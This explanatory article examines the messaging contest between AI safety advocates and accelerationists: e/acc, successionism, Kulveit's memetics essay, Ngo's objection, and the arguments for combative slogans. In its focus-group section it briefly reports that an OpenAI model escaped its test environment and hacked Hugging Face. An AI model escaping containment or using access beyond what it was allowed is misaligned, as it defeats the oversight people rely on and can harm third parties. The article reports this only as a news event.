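# Memetic warfare between AI safety advocates and accelerationists, and whether escalation helps the safety cause

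## Who are the opposing camps, and what is memetic warfare?

Memetic warfare is a contest in which each side designs and spreads memes to strengthen its own view and discredit the other's. A meme here is any idea, phrase or image that people copy from one another. Two loose alliances have fought such a contest over artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2022. AI safety advocates campaign for limits on AI development because they fear it could cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. Their opponents, the accelerationists, believe companies should develop AI as fast as possible, with little or no regulation. Much of the early contest took place on social media. By 2026 both alliances were also funding election campaigns, partly through super PACs (US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates).

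Some safety advocates want to answer ridicule and accusation in kind, while others expect that to damage the safety cause.

### Where the words come from

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) as a name for units of culture, such as tunes and catchphrases, that pass from person to person, change along the way and compete for attention. He shortened a Greek root for imitation so that the word would rhyme with "gene". A meme spreads when people repeat it, which they may do for many reasons besides its being true. A memeplex is a set of memes that spread together and support each other, as the doctrines of an ideology do. The psychologist Susan Blackmore popularized the term, short for "meme complex", in the late 1990s.

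The term "memetic warfare" comes from military writing. In 2005, Michael Prosser, a US Marine officer, proposed a "Meme Warfare Center" that the US military never built. The American entrepreneur Jeff Giesea described memetic warfare as a competition over narrative, ideas and social control on social media in *It's time to embrace memetic warfare* (2016), an article for the journal of NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga. He wanted more aggressive tactics against opponents such as the Islamic State.

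Scholars have never agreed on a theory of memetics, so "memetic warfare" is more a metaphor from biology than an application of science. In the AI dispute, it means coining labels, writing manifestos and mocking opponents, all fairly familiar activities. Participants call the short, memorable messages they make for use against the other side "ammunition." NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions, quotes an example that the US Defense Department posted in September 2026: "Americanism, not effective altruism."

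### The camps in late 2026

Effective altruism (EA), the target of that slogan, is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety work, but safety advocates are a wider group, and they differ in how drastic their proposals are and how close they are to the industry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called in September 2026 for a worldwide slowdown. *Doomers and boosters*, an AFP guide published in the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard*, presents him as the main voice of alarm inside the industry and notes that critics call his stance hypocritical because Anthropic itself builds cutting-edge AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems, used to work at Google and now warns about AI from outside the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*,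 a scenario in which superhuman AI could bring about human extinction by the mid-2030s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds the most extreme position of the four. He has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, and he wants governments to halt AI development.

Opponents call AI safety advocates "doomers". NPR describes the word as an insult that rival factions use, mostly against effective altruists. The Standard uses it as a neutral heading for everyone from Amodei to Yudkowsky, which suggests the label has spread beyond the people who mean it as an insult.

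Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous users of Twitter, now X, and its name parodies effective altruism. Its best-known founder wrote as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Another early author goes by Bayeslord. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their own profiles in 2023, which brought the movement far more attention than its size would have drawn. It is unclear how many people still use the label, but the policy behind it has powerful supporters who never used it.

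Many of those supporters belong to what NPR calls the tech right. They share e/acc's hostility to regulation but justify it on nationalist grounds, arguing that rules could let China overtake the United States. Andreessen also belongs to this group, as do his business partner Ben Horowitz and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has become a leading opponent of a slowdown. Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, makes the more commercial argument that small companies cannot absorb the costs of safety rules.

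Populists in both US parties want limits on AI, often for reasons that have little to do with human extinction. On the right, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson talk about lost jobs, the political power of technology companies, child safety and threats to religious and social values. In September 2026, Bannon appeared on the same side as the socialist senator Bernie Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. According to NPR, their demands differed. Sanders called for an immediate pause until scientists establish clear safety rules, a permanent ban on AI more intelligent than humans in all domains, and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulator and the exclusion of China from American AI technology.

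### Accelerationism and successionism

Accelerationism is older than e/acc. The British critic Benjamin Noys took the word from the science-fiction author Roger Zelazny and gave it its political sense, using it to criticise thinkers who hoped to intensify capitalism until it turned into something else. The philosopher Nick Land became the best known of those thinkers. Verdon and Bayeslord tried to ground e/acc in physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022).

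They start from a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England, that matter under a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so as to absorb and use up more of it. Life, on their reading, is a product of this tendency, and intelligence is a quicker way of finding energy and resources. They extend the idea to companies and states, which compete for resources as organisms do, and conclude that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whoever can use them. From genetics they take Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In symbols, their version of it is

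dw̄/dt ∝ Var(w)

where w is the fitness of a member of the population and w̄ the average: the more fitness varies among the members, the faster the average rises. Regulation reduces variety, so it slows adaptation, and regulators in any case work with models too simple for the economy they are trying to steer. Verdon and Bayeslord therefore want markets left free to find uses for each new technology. They also want people to speed the process up, in keeping with what they call the "will of the universe".

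Much of this is analogy. Fisher's theorem concerns heritable differences among organisms that reproduce, and companies do not inherit traits in that sense. The step from the physics to the advice is weaker still, because a tendency in nature does not show what people ought to want. A reader commenting on the post illustrated this with a doctor who leaves a woman's cancer untreated so that the nutrients in her body can return to the ecosystem. The economic claim, that many competing firms discover good uses for a technology sooner than a central planner would, does not depend on thermodynamics, so one can accept it and reject everything else in the text.

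The physics does explain e/acc's most notorious sentence, Verdon and Bayeslord's statement that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". If intelligence and its growth are what count, the kind of body that carries them should not matter. Verdon and Bayeslord add that "parts of e/acc", Verdon included, are post-humanists, who think that consciousness will have to move into non-biological hardware to reach the stars. The two want consciousness to spread, and they predict that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious ones, which they call "zombies". They support this prediction only with a brief appeal to thermodynamics and evolution, and if it is wrong, faster development could destroy consciousness.

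Other accelerationists want AI to serve people. According to NPR, they commonly promise medical advances, higher productivity and living standards, and machines to do dangerous or unpleasant work. Andreessen expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, which assumes there will be people to fill them.

Successionism is the view that it would be good, deserved or inevitable for AI to replace humanity, and that people should therefore not resist it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), has argued for a version of it, as has the writer Daniel Faggella, who wants humanity to build a "worthy successor". In milder forms, people survive but let machines run the world. Stronger forms accept a future with no humans at all, as long as the AIs lead valuable lives. Some of Faggella's readers think the label is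 unfair to him, because they understand him to be asking what kind of process should shape the future, without assuming that humans must disappear from it.

Accelerationism concerns speed and regulation, while successionism concerns who should inherit the future, so a person can hold one view without the other. Someone who wants AI to cure diseases quickly can be horrified by the idea of humans being replaced. A successionist has a reason to go slowly if they fear that a hurried AI would make a poor heir. Verdon holds both views, at least in part.

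Nobody has a reliable count of successionists. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, relays Critch's impression that a small share of AI professionals thought the world would be fairer if AI killed everyone. This suggests that some people in the industry hold successionist views, but it is one man's recollection, covers only one unusual reason for holding the view, and gives no grounds for attributing it to accelerationists in general. Faggella has defended humanity's replacement at length, so campaigners who say he welcomes it are describing his stated position, but they would need separate evidence to say the same of Huang.

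### Why there are more than two sides

NPR cautions that the dispute "is not a simple clash between two opposing sides". There is also an AI ethics camp, whose best-known members include Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper critical of language models. People in this camp care about harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

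Häggström distinguishes three camps, AI ethics, AI safety and accelerationism, and observes that people have proposed every alliance of two against the third. In June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell publicly debated the safety advocates Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark on whether AI threatens human existence. Häggström, who sides mainly with AI safety, would prefer ethics and safety to unite against accelerationism, since both favor caution. The AI ethicist Émile Torres groups safety advocates with accelerationists because both communities have roots in the same futurist movements, and suspects that safety advocates would join the race to superintelligence as soon as they thought it safe. Each grouping fits a different question: whether extinction is a real danger, whether AI should slow down, and whether anyone should ever build superintelligence.

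Some individuals have also changed position, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. He signed a statement on extinction risk and favoured regulation in 2023, had softened his position by mid-2025, and in September 2026 agreed with Amodei that a slower pace was needed. Elon Musk has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, yet he founded his own AI company and then endorsed Amodei's call. The newspaper places Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the middle, as someone who takes the risks seriously and asks for "smart regulation". Another school regards AI as a normal technology and rejects both the utopian and the catastrophic forecasts.

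This matters for tactics because an attack on Andreessen also reaches Altman and Hassabis, whose companies will build the systems in question, and voters who distrust Silicon Valley about as much as they distrust effective altruists.

### Four kinds of message

Each message in this contest refutes a claim, exposes a vested interest, explains a belief by the believer's psychology, or denounces a person, and a message can do more than one of these.

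Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) tries to refute the fear of mass unemployment. According to NPR, he argued that earlier waves of automation created more jobs and economic activity than they eliminated. Readers can test that claim against economic history and ask whether a technology able to do most mental work would follow the same pattern. They can do both without knowing anything about the motives of the people who worry.

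The Standard reports that accelerationists accuse "doomers" of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Safety advocates can reply that many accelerationists make their fortunes from AI. Either accusation may be accurate, and a financial interest gives the public a reason to check a speaker's claims. But it doesn't make those claims false, whether Anthropic profits from saying AI is dangerous or Nvidia profits from saying it is safe.

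Häggström gives a careful example of psychological explanation from the safety side, although his subject is AI ethicists and not accelerationists. He first sets out the case for extinction risk and argues that these critics rarely offer good arguments against it, and only then looks for other causes of their disbelief. He suggests that speakers who habitually open their talks with a jibe about the *Terminator* films may come to believe it, and that people who see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that would kill everyone alike. He labels all this speculation, and he concedes that his own side may have confused its critics by dwelling on generations in the distant future. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, has similarly explained successionism as a meme that comforts people who build AI.

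Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, denounced both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, accusing them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He named the companies, but his moral criticism applies to the people who run them. Accelerationists also use denunciation when they call the safety movement a "cult". The insult is also a psychological explanation, since it implies that members believe what the group tells them to believe. Many other messages also mix these kinds.

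A message is combative if it goes beyond refuting a claim by exposing opponents' interests, explaining their beliefs by their psychology, or denouncing them morally. Such a message can be polite, as Häggström's psychological section is throughout, and a scathing refutation doesn't count as combative if it addresses only the claim.

Safety advocates already refute accelerationists' claims, and they could keep doing so if they escalated. They disagree about whether to use more of the other three kinds of message, and which ones. A message that supporters applaud may not persuade undecided people. A message that raises the salience of AI risk, meaning the weight people give it compared with other issues, may also antagonize officials whose help the advocates need.

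## Is it fair to explain successionism as a meme that comforts AI builders?

In October 2025, Jan Kulveit published the essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* on LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers use. He believes successionism is false and dangerous, but instead of answering its arguments, he explains why people might find it attractive and spread it whether or not it is true. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objected in the comments that the essay was a new weapon in the fight between safety advocates and accelerationists.

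### Kulveit's mechanism

Kulveit starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain predicts sensory input and revises its models of the world to reduce its errors. An idea can spread because it improves those predictions, like a rule about which clouds bring rain. It can also spread because it resolves a conflict between two of a person's beliefs, relieving the discomfort psychologists call cognitive dissonance. When many people feel the same conflict, many will be receptive to an idea that resolves it, whether or not the idea is true. Nobody has to design the idea, because people vary and recombine what they have heard and repeat the versions that bring relief.

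One commenter thought the conflict was really between a prediction and a wish, since people want to be the heroes of their own stories. If so, motivated reasoning might explain some of the same facts without the neuroscience.

Kulveit finds five sources of tension around AI. In the one he calls the builder's dilemma, most people who advance AI know the argument that humans may not stay in control of much more powerful minds, yet they work to create such minds and, like almost everyone, want to think of themselves as good. People also grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, and fear ending up on the wrong side of history. The fifth source is that warnings about AI clash with centuries of experience in which technology made life better. He says the tension is strongest for those closest to AI development and grows as human-level AI approaches.

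The builder's dilemma is real. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the public alarm that September when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) had earlier described "doomer accelerationists", who on a good day think that building AI will help people learn to control it, and on a bad day admit that it won't and hope for the best. They felt the conflict Kulveit describes, but they responded with a vague hope, which is far weaker than a belief that AI deserves to inherit the world.

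Under an ideology that removed the tension completely, builders would be heroes for their work, history would be on their side and the future would be good. Kulveit expects such ideologies to reuse existing ideas. Some lower the value of humanity, for instance by dwelling on human cruelty or damage to nature. Others raise the standing of AI by extending the fight against racism to digital minds or describing AIs as humanity's children. Still others present the outcome as inevitable. He traces another, the celebration of strength and conquest, to Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists.

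Two of his examples express accelerationism rather than successionism. To illustrate the celebration of strength, he quotes Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, but Andreessen writes there that people "will always be the masters of technology", which is the opposite of handing the world to machines. A hasty reader could miss this and think that Andreessen wants humanity gone. For inevitability, he quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten a technological revolution or wait for others to start it.

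AI systems may also spread successionist ideas. Kulveit describes two opposing pressures on the characters that chatbots adopt. Without moderation, characters last if they win people's attention and protection, often by claiming to be conscious or talking of a partnership between humans and AI. Companies, however, push towards assistants that seem harmless and often deny being conscious. He calls the overall effect unclear, but expects successionist ideas to spread more where they match what chatbots already tell people.

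Kulveit develops this in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 a prophecy spread among the Xhosa people of southern Africa that their ancestors would return and drive out the British if they killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and around 40,000 people starved. Nobody believes the prophecy today, because ideas that destroy their believers tend to die with them. Ideas that spread mainly among AI systems would escape this limit, much as a virus that lives in one species can be deadly to another. A reader objected that an idea that can spread without people need not harm them. Most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa believers, yet the Xhosa now number more than nine million. Kulveit thinks such ideas would more likely persuade people to pour resources into spreading them.

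*The Memetics of AI Successionism* mainly proposes awareness as a defence. Someone drawn to a surprisingly neat answer, especially one that casts them as a hero, should stop and ask why. The paper calls this a "weak antibody" and also suggests spending time in nature or sitting with the discomfort. It calls for better arguments for keeping humans in charge, and warns against relying on the claim that AI will never be capable, which further progress would refute, or on a flat denial that AIs could ever matter morally. An appendix gives counter-arguments that the paper treats as sound: humanity could become much wiser before deciding on any handover, a handover might destroy valuable things that nobody yet understands, and most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery.

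### Ngo's objection

Ngo agreed that memetic forces are powerful and underrated, but he thought the essay was a small step backwards in understanding them. He considered it bad form to psychologise political opponents before answering their arguments. He also objected that Kulveit had tied a general theory to one contested example, like a course on cognitive biases that keeps using Republicans to illustrate them. Readers who hold the contested view are likely to reject the theory along with the example. Ngo admitted that he had made the same mistake in a post that introduced a general concept by analysing "wokeness", and that he had since become reluctant to send it to people.

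Ngo argued that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. He saw Kulveit's essay as the safety memeplex developing a new weapon, which was to explain opponents' views by their memetic origins. Accelerationists had been psychologising safety advocates for some time, and safety advocates had done it back, so only the sophistication was new. The thread gave his view some support, because another reader had turned Kulveit's appendix into slogans and then regretted making ammunition after seeing Ngo's comment.

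Ngo would have preferred three separate posts. The first would explain how memeplexes work, neutrally enough for both sides to accept it. The second would rebut successionism, and in the third Kulveit would explain why it spreads. Ngo added that a single post covering these points in the same order would also have been an improvement.

Kulveit replied that readers miss the point of an abstract account without an example, but accepted that he could have used several examples instead of one. He also had notes, but no draft, on the "doom memeplex". His concerns partly overlapped with Ngo's, and he thought other writers had already covered the subject well for that audience. Another reader thought separate posts were unnecessary because plenty of people had already written about the other two topics.

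Kulveit also said he had the impression that explaining the memetics of almost any ideology tends to weaken it. This supports Ngo's case more than Kulveit's. If Kulveit is right, the explanation is a symmetric weapon, a means of persuasion that works equally well for true and false claims, so its success against successionism would not show whether successionism is wrong. Ngo's order would reduce this problem, because readers would judge the arguments before hearing why someone might want to believe them. Häggström used that order when he speculated about AI ethicists.

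### The same method applied to doom

Many readers of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* believe that AI will probably kill everyone, so their own belief is a good test of the essay's method of explaining beliefs by their appeal. The commenter who announced that LessWrong was featuring the essay wondered, but was unsure, whether a very high estimate of doom is the comfortable position. Someone who already expects to lose is hurt little by more bad news, and can fight for the sake of dignity without worrying that their own failure might decide the fate of the world. Another commenter cited the economist Tyler Cowen, who has suggested that people are drawn to believing in extinction risk partly because it makes them feel they have a secret, momentous insight.

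Kulveit's requirements for a comforting ideology lead to a similar conclusion. People who are convinced of doom and campaign against it can see themselves as heroes on the right side of history, but they can't expect a good future. If comfort mattered most, their belief should spread less easily than successionism. Yet fear of AI is far more common than the wish for a machine successor, so comfort cannot be the main thing that decides which beliefs about AI spread. Kulveit says in the comments that memes succeed for many other reasons.

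It is also too easy to explain beliefs this way. The belief that AI will be a worthy heir can be called comforting because it means the future will be good, but so can the belief that AI will kill everyone, because then nothing can get worse. Anyone who offers such an explanation needs separate evidence that people were distressed before they adopted the belief and felt better afterwards.

### When an explanation counts against a belief

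Rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, and benzene does have a ring structure.

The origin of a belief becomes relevant when someone offers the fact that people hold it as evidence that it is true. Let B be the fact that many AI builders hold a view, and T the view's being true. Bayes' rule then gives

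P(T | B) / P(not T | B) = [P(B | T) / P(B | not T)] × [P(T) / P(not T)]

The left side is the odds that the view is true given that the builders hold it, and the last fraction is the odds before anyone knew what they thought. If builders believe it purely for comfort, they would be equally likely to believe it whether it was true or false. The middle fraction is then 1, so their agreement doesn't change the odds. Even if Kulveit were right about the builders' motives, he would have shown only that their belief isn't evidence either way, and the arguments for successionism would still need answers.

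Explaining successionism as a comforting meme does little harm to successionists, because they seldom ask anyone to take their word for it. Faggella argues that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that AI might carry it further than people can, and a listener can assess that argument without trusting him. Safety advocates have more to lose, because they often cite prominent researchers' extinction estimates as a reason for alarm, and those estimates are evidence only if the researchers' beliefs respond to the facts. If the public came to see opinions about AI as coping mechanisms, that could hurt the safety cause more than its opponents.

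A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* raised a broader worry based on process reliabilism, which the commenter mistakenly called an account of truth. The theory holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs. Some successionists may have reached their conclusions through such a process, by reasoning carefully about value and consciousness. Anyone who dismisses those conclusions as a search for relief could dismiss almost any belief the same way.

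Kulveit replied that successionism needs a special explanation because the usual ones fail. He says it doesn't help people predict events or cooperate, and he doesn't find it convincing on its merits. He argues that ethics and long-range forecasting are so hard that people can find a profound-sounding case for almost any conclusion, so he expects most of them to choose the one that fits what they already believe. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses, but he gave no count. The difficulty of ethics is also a reason to be less certain that successionism is false.

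Researchers can study such opinions without guessing at motives. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' views on AI risk into chains of reasons. In one chain, machines can hibernate and repair themselves while human bodies are fragile, so only machines will survive over cosmic timescales. A critic can dispute that conclusion, or accept it and ask why it should justify replacing people now.

### Did successionists ever feel the dread?

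Kulveit's explanation works only if AI troubled successionists before they adopted successionism. One commenter on his essay doubted this and suspected him of assuming that other people think the way he does. The commenter thought most successionists had trusted in progress from the start and so never seriously considered the dangers. Kulveit, however, sees that same trust as a source of distress because it conflicts with the warnings about AI.

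In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel recounts a symposium that Faggella held in New York in September 2025. A researcher from a major AI company told her "cheerfully" that he could accept human extinction, because AIs trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. His cheerfulness is consistent with both explanations, since his beliefs may have relieved his dread or he may never have felt any.

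Faggella doesn't fit the builder's dilemma well, since Vox describes him as an AI market researcher. According to the chapter list of a January interview in the NonZero Newsletter (2026), his interest in AI research came from positive psychology, the study of what makes people flourish. Defenders of Kulveit can reply, as one commenter did, that the other four tensions also affect people who don't build AI. On that reading, the account covers more people but no longer explains why builders in particular would need comforting.

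Other people can at least give an argument for their view. A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* who does not work in AI reasoned that humanity will sooner or later find ways to destroy itself, with or without AI, and that a powerful AI would be better at protecting itself, so building one makes it more likely that some intelligence survives. This depends on a bleak and unproven estimate of humanity's chances without AI, but critics can challenge that estimate directly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whom Kulveit quotes on inevitability, have also argued against the case for doom, treating Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the closest thing to a standard statement of it. Kulveit could still say that such people adopted the belief first and looked for reasons later, and a written argument does not show which came first.

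The idea is also older than today's AI industry. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, author of *Mind Children* (1988), welcoming an age in which "the children of our minds" take over from humanity. Kulveit can accept this, since he expects ideologies to reuse old material, but he then has to explain why this one is spreading now. *The People Cheering for Humanity's End* finds related views far from AI, among novelists, philosophers and paleontologists who welcome the end of human dominance, some out of revulsion at the destruction of nature. Samuel offers another explanation on the podcast The Gray Area, that successionism borrows from old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence.

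### What could confirm or refute the account

Researchers could test Kulveit's claim that the tension is strongest close to AI development. If he is right, developers who think extinction likely should accept successionism more often than developers who think it unlikely, and more often than similar computer scientists in other fields. That difference alone would not confirm his account, because people who already like the idea of a machine successor may choose to work in AI. A better study would follow people for several years to see whether dread came before the belief and eased after it. If most successionists held the view before they worked in AI, or recalled no dread, the account would be wrong about them.

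Kulveit would also need to predict how common successionism should be compared with other beliefs that comfort builders. He says that they can relieve the same tension by deciding that the risk is low, or that it is better for good people to build AI first. Without that prediction, finding very few successionists would not count against his explanation.

Nobody appears to have run such a study, or even a survey that asks AI developers whether they would accept the replacement of humanity. The best available figure is a guess by Andrew Critch, whose impression of his colleagues Häggström relayed. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who were not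 a representative sample. He also has a stake in the number, because his forecast that humanity will probably die out by 2050 depends partly on such people gaining power. He lists motives that include selfishness, short-sightedness, hatred of humanity, romantic attachment to an AI and the feeling that AIs are humanity's children, and few of these have much to do with easing a builder's conscience.

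*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports survey data on a related belief. Of the 254 AI researchers who answered the question, about two thirds thought AI capable of suffering could one day exist. Researchers also rated how much various capacities contribute to a being's claim to moral consideration, on a scale from 0 to 4. Emotions averaged 2.96 and intelligence 1.58. Many researchers accept that an AI could matter morally, but their ratings give little support to the idea that a more intelligent being has a better claim to the future.

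The evidence that successionism is growing is also weak. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says the idea is gradually gaining momentum, but it cites Samuel for this, so it adds no independent evidence. Samuel reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, but this was an invitation-only event devoted to the idea. Faggella told a dissenting speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Campaigners can quote the symposium's speakers as proof that some in the industry would accept human extinction. They can't show that these people believe it for comfort without knowing what they felt before they believed it, and no one has asked them.

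## Why do some safety advocates want more combative messages?

The reader who turned Kulveit's counter-arguments into slogans wrote more than two dozen in about an hour. "IQ before AI" summarized his argument that humanity should become wiser first. "ChatGPT 8 Wants Little Timmy's Atoms" summarized his argument about force and borrowed Yudkowsky's image of an AI that uses people as raw material. Another was "AI Replacement is Literally Fascism". When the reader regretted having made ammunition, a commenter called Haiku asked what the harm was. Haiku argued that survival implies winning, winning involves fighting, and fighting requires good ammunition.

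### The ammunition argument

Haiku defended this chain by arguing that surviving without winning, winning without fighting and fighting without ammunition were each less likely to work. Successionism might be so distasteful that people can safely ignore it, but Haiku didn't want to bet on that while large podcasts were giving successionists a platform. Haiku even defended the phrase "stop trying to murder our children, you sick freaks". It was hostile and intellectually unsatisfying, but Haiku could not think of a good argument for keeping it out of public debate.

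The first premise, that survival implies winning, holds only if AI threatens human survival and politics decides the outcome. People might also survive because very powerful AI is too hard to build, or because engineers learn to control it. An advocate who thinks both unlikely can accept the premise, but "winning" then has to mean effective limits on AI in China as well as the United States. Defeating successionism would not achieve that, because a company that builds AI for profit, or a government that builds it out of fear of a rival, has reason to continue even if nobody involved wants humanity replaced.

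A better argument is that winning involves some kind of fight, because wealthy companies oppose limits on AI and private persuasion has not been enough to overcome their opposition. At a conference in the European Parliament, one member told campaigners that she agreed with them but could not act without public support.

"Fighting" can mean contesting a policy or insulting a person. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contests a policy. It attacks a "race to replace" people at work, in relationships and in positions of authority, and mentions successionists only as "an influential fringe". AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes a coalition of Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups behind the declaration. Tegmark, who chairs the institute, criticised AI but also praised what it could do for humanity.

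Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to pause the most advanced AI development. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, she posted one word, "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, an interview with her. The post might discourage other researchers from taking such jobs, but it gives voters no reason to support a pause.

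Haiku's argument supports contesting policy, because legislators are unlikely to impose costly limits that nobody demands, but it does not show that advocates need to insult anyone. Another commenter in the thread went further, predicting that if humanity survives, it will probably be because someone turned the public's anger at an out-group against AI development. That approach would require hostility, but the commenter gave no evidence that anger would produce the right laws.

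The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* allows a rough comparison of an attack with a gentler appeal. It asked American voters whether they agreed with various public figures' statements about AI. Senator Josh Hawley's charge that AI works against the working man and for a rich elite won 44% agreement. That was more than the 32% for a statement by the accelerationist Andreessen, but less than the 60% for Pope Leo's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment." The statements also made different claims, so tone may not explain the gaps.

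The last premise, that fighting requires ammunition, is true in the sense that every campaign needs memorable messages. One commenter objected that trust often rests on institutions rather than messages. Bakers don't advertise their bread as free of anthrax, because food safety works well enough that buyers don't think about it. But people had to campaign for food safety laws before they could take them for granted.

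Safety advocates can make an effective case with a news story, without insults or slogans. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with that story. Most participants had not heard it, many were horrified, and the firm judged that it had a sizeable effect.

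The firm also made other changes in the new script, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. The incident may therefore not fully explain the better response, and focus groups cannot show how many voters would react the same way. Still, the most persuasive new material was an account of a real event, which an opponent would have to answer with facts.

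Even if every premise is true, Haiku's argument shows only that safety advocates need some good messages. It gives no way to tell which messages win support and which lose it, so it cannot justify the line about "sick freaks".

### Opponents attack anyway

In 2023, Elmore made a broader case for taking AI risk to the public. She argued that safety advocates had relied almost entirely on the "inside game" of technical research, jobs at AI companies and quiet influence in government. If they stayed out of public debate, she said, the campaign messages people heard about AI would come from the industry and politicians instead. She recognised that publicity could turn AI risk into a partisan issue, but expected that to happen whether or not safety advocates took part.

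Elmore's model was the animal welfare movement. The Humane League negotiates with food companies but also protests against them, and more radical groups have broken into factory farms to film the conditions. Companies concede more readily when refusing would hurt them. Elmore also expected radical demands to make moderate ones look reasonable, an example of the radical flank effect. She thought trying to influence AI companies from within had a weakness too, because many people find it hard to believe that someone who helps to build a technology thinks it might kill everyone. They may suspect a plot to get favourable regulation.

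She preferred the message "Pause AI" because it is short and hard to misread, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. She wanted companies to have to prove their systems safe before building them, instead of critics having to prove them dangerous. She cited polls from 2023 in which 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause, although a replication by the research group Rethink Priorities found 51%. Most of this is a case for public pressure, which a campaign could apply without exposing, psychologising or denouncing anybody.

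Advocates of combative messages also have to argue that restraint is one-sided. Accelerationists already mock the safety movement, and if safety advocates hold back, they argue, undecided people will hear only the accelerationists' accusations.

Retaliation helps safety advocates if it takes more support from their opponents than it loses them among people who dislike attacks. Who attacked first matters only if it changes one of these effects. It might, because listeners may forgive a reply more readily than an unprovoked insult. Retaliation could also deter further attacks, as it sometimes does between two governments. But deterrence seems unlikely here, because no leader could agree to a truce on behalf of investors, politicians and thousands of pseudonymous accounts.

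Opponents don't always attack, either. Barnett and colleagues begin their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world, and then say they want to engage with those critics. A safety advocate who replied with an insult would be escalating the conflict.

### The argument from candour

Soares, who is also the president of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, makes a different case for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He wants people who fear extinction, particularly those who work in policy, to say so loudly and often. He argues that listeners pick up on shame, so they are likely to dismiss the danger if the speaker treats it as an embarrassing belief and more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious threat.

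Soares describes a dinner at which the other guests softened their message to an elected official who was already more alarmed than they sounded. He had urged them to speak their minds, but the boldest warning they managed was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI that improves itself could wipe out humanity and that the process might start in as little as three years.

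Soares also blames timidity for the failure of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He says the bill more or less required companies to file annual safety reports, though it also required developers to be able to shut their models down. He had advised the drafters to be explicit about extinction and to propose much stronger rules. A friend who helped draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been weaker. Soares drew the opposite lesson from remarks by Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who objected that regulation would help China or protect established companies. He thought both men treated AI as an ordinary industry because the bill did. He argues that people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports, and that listeners notice this inconsistency.

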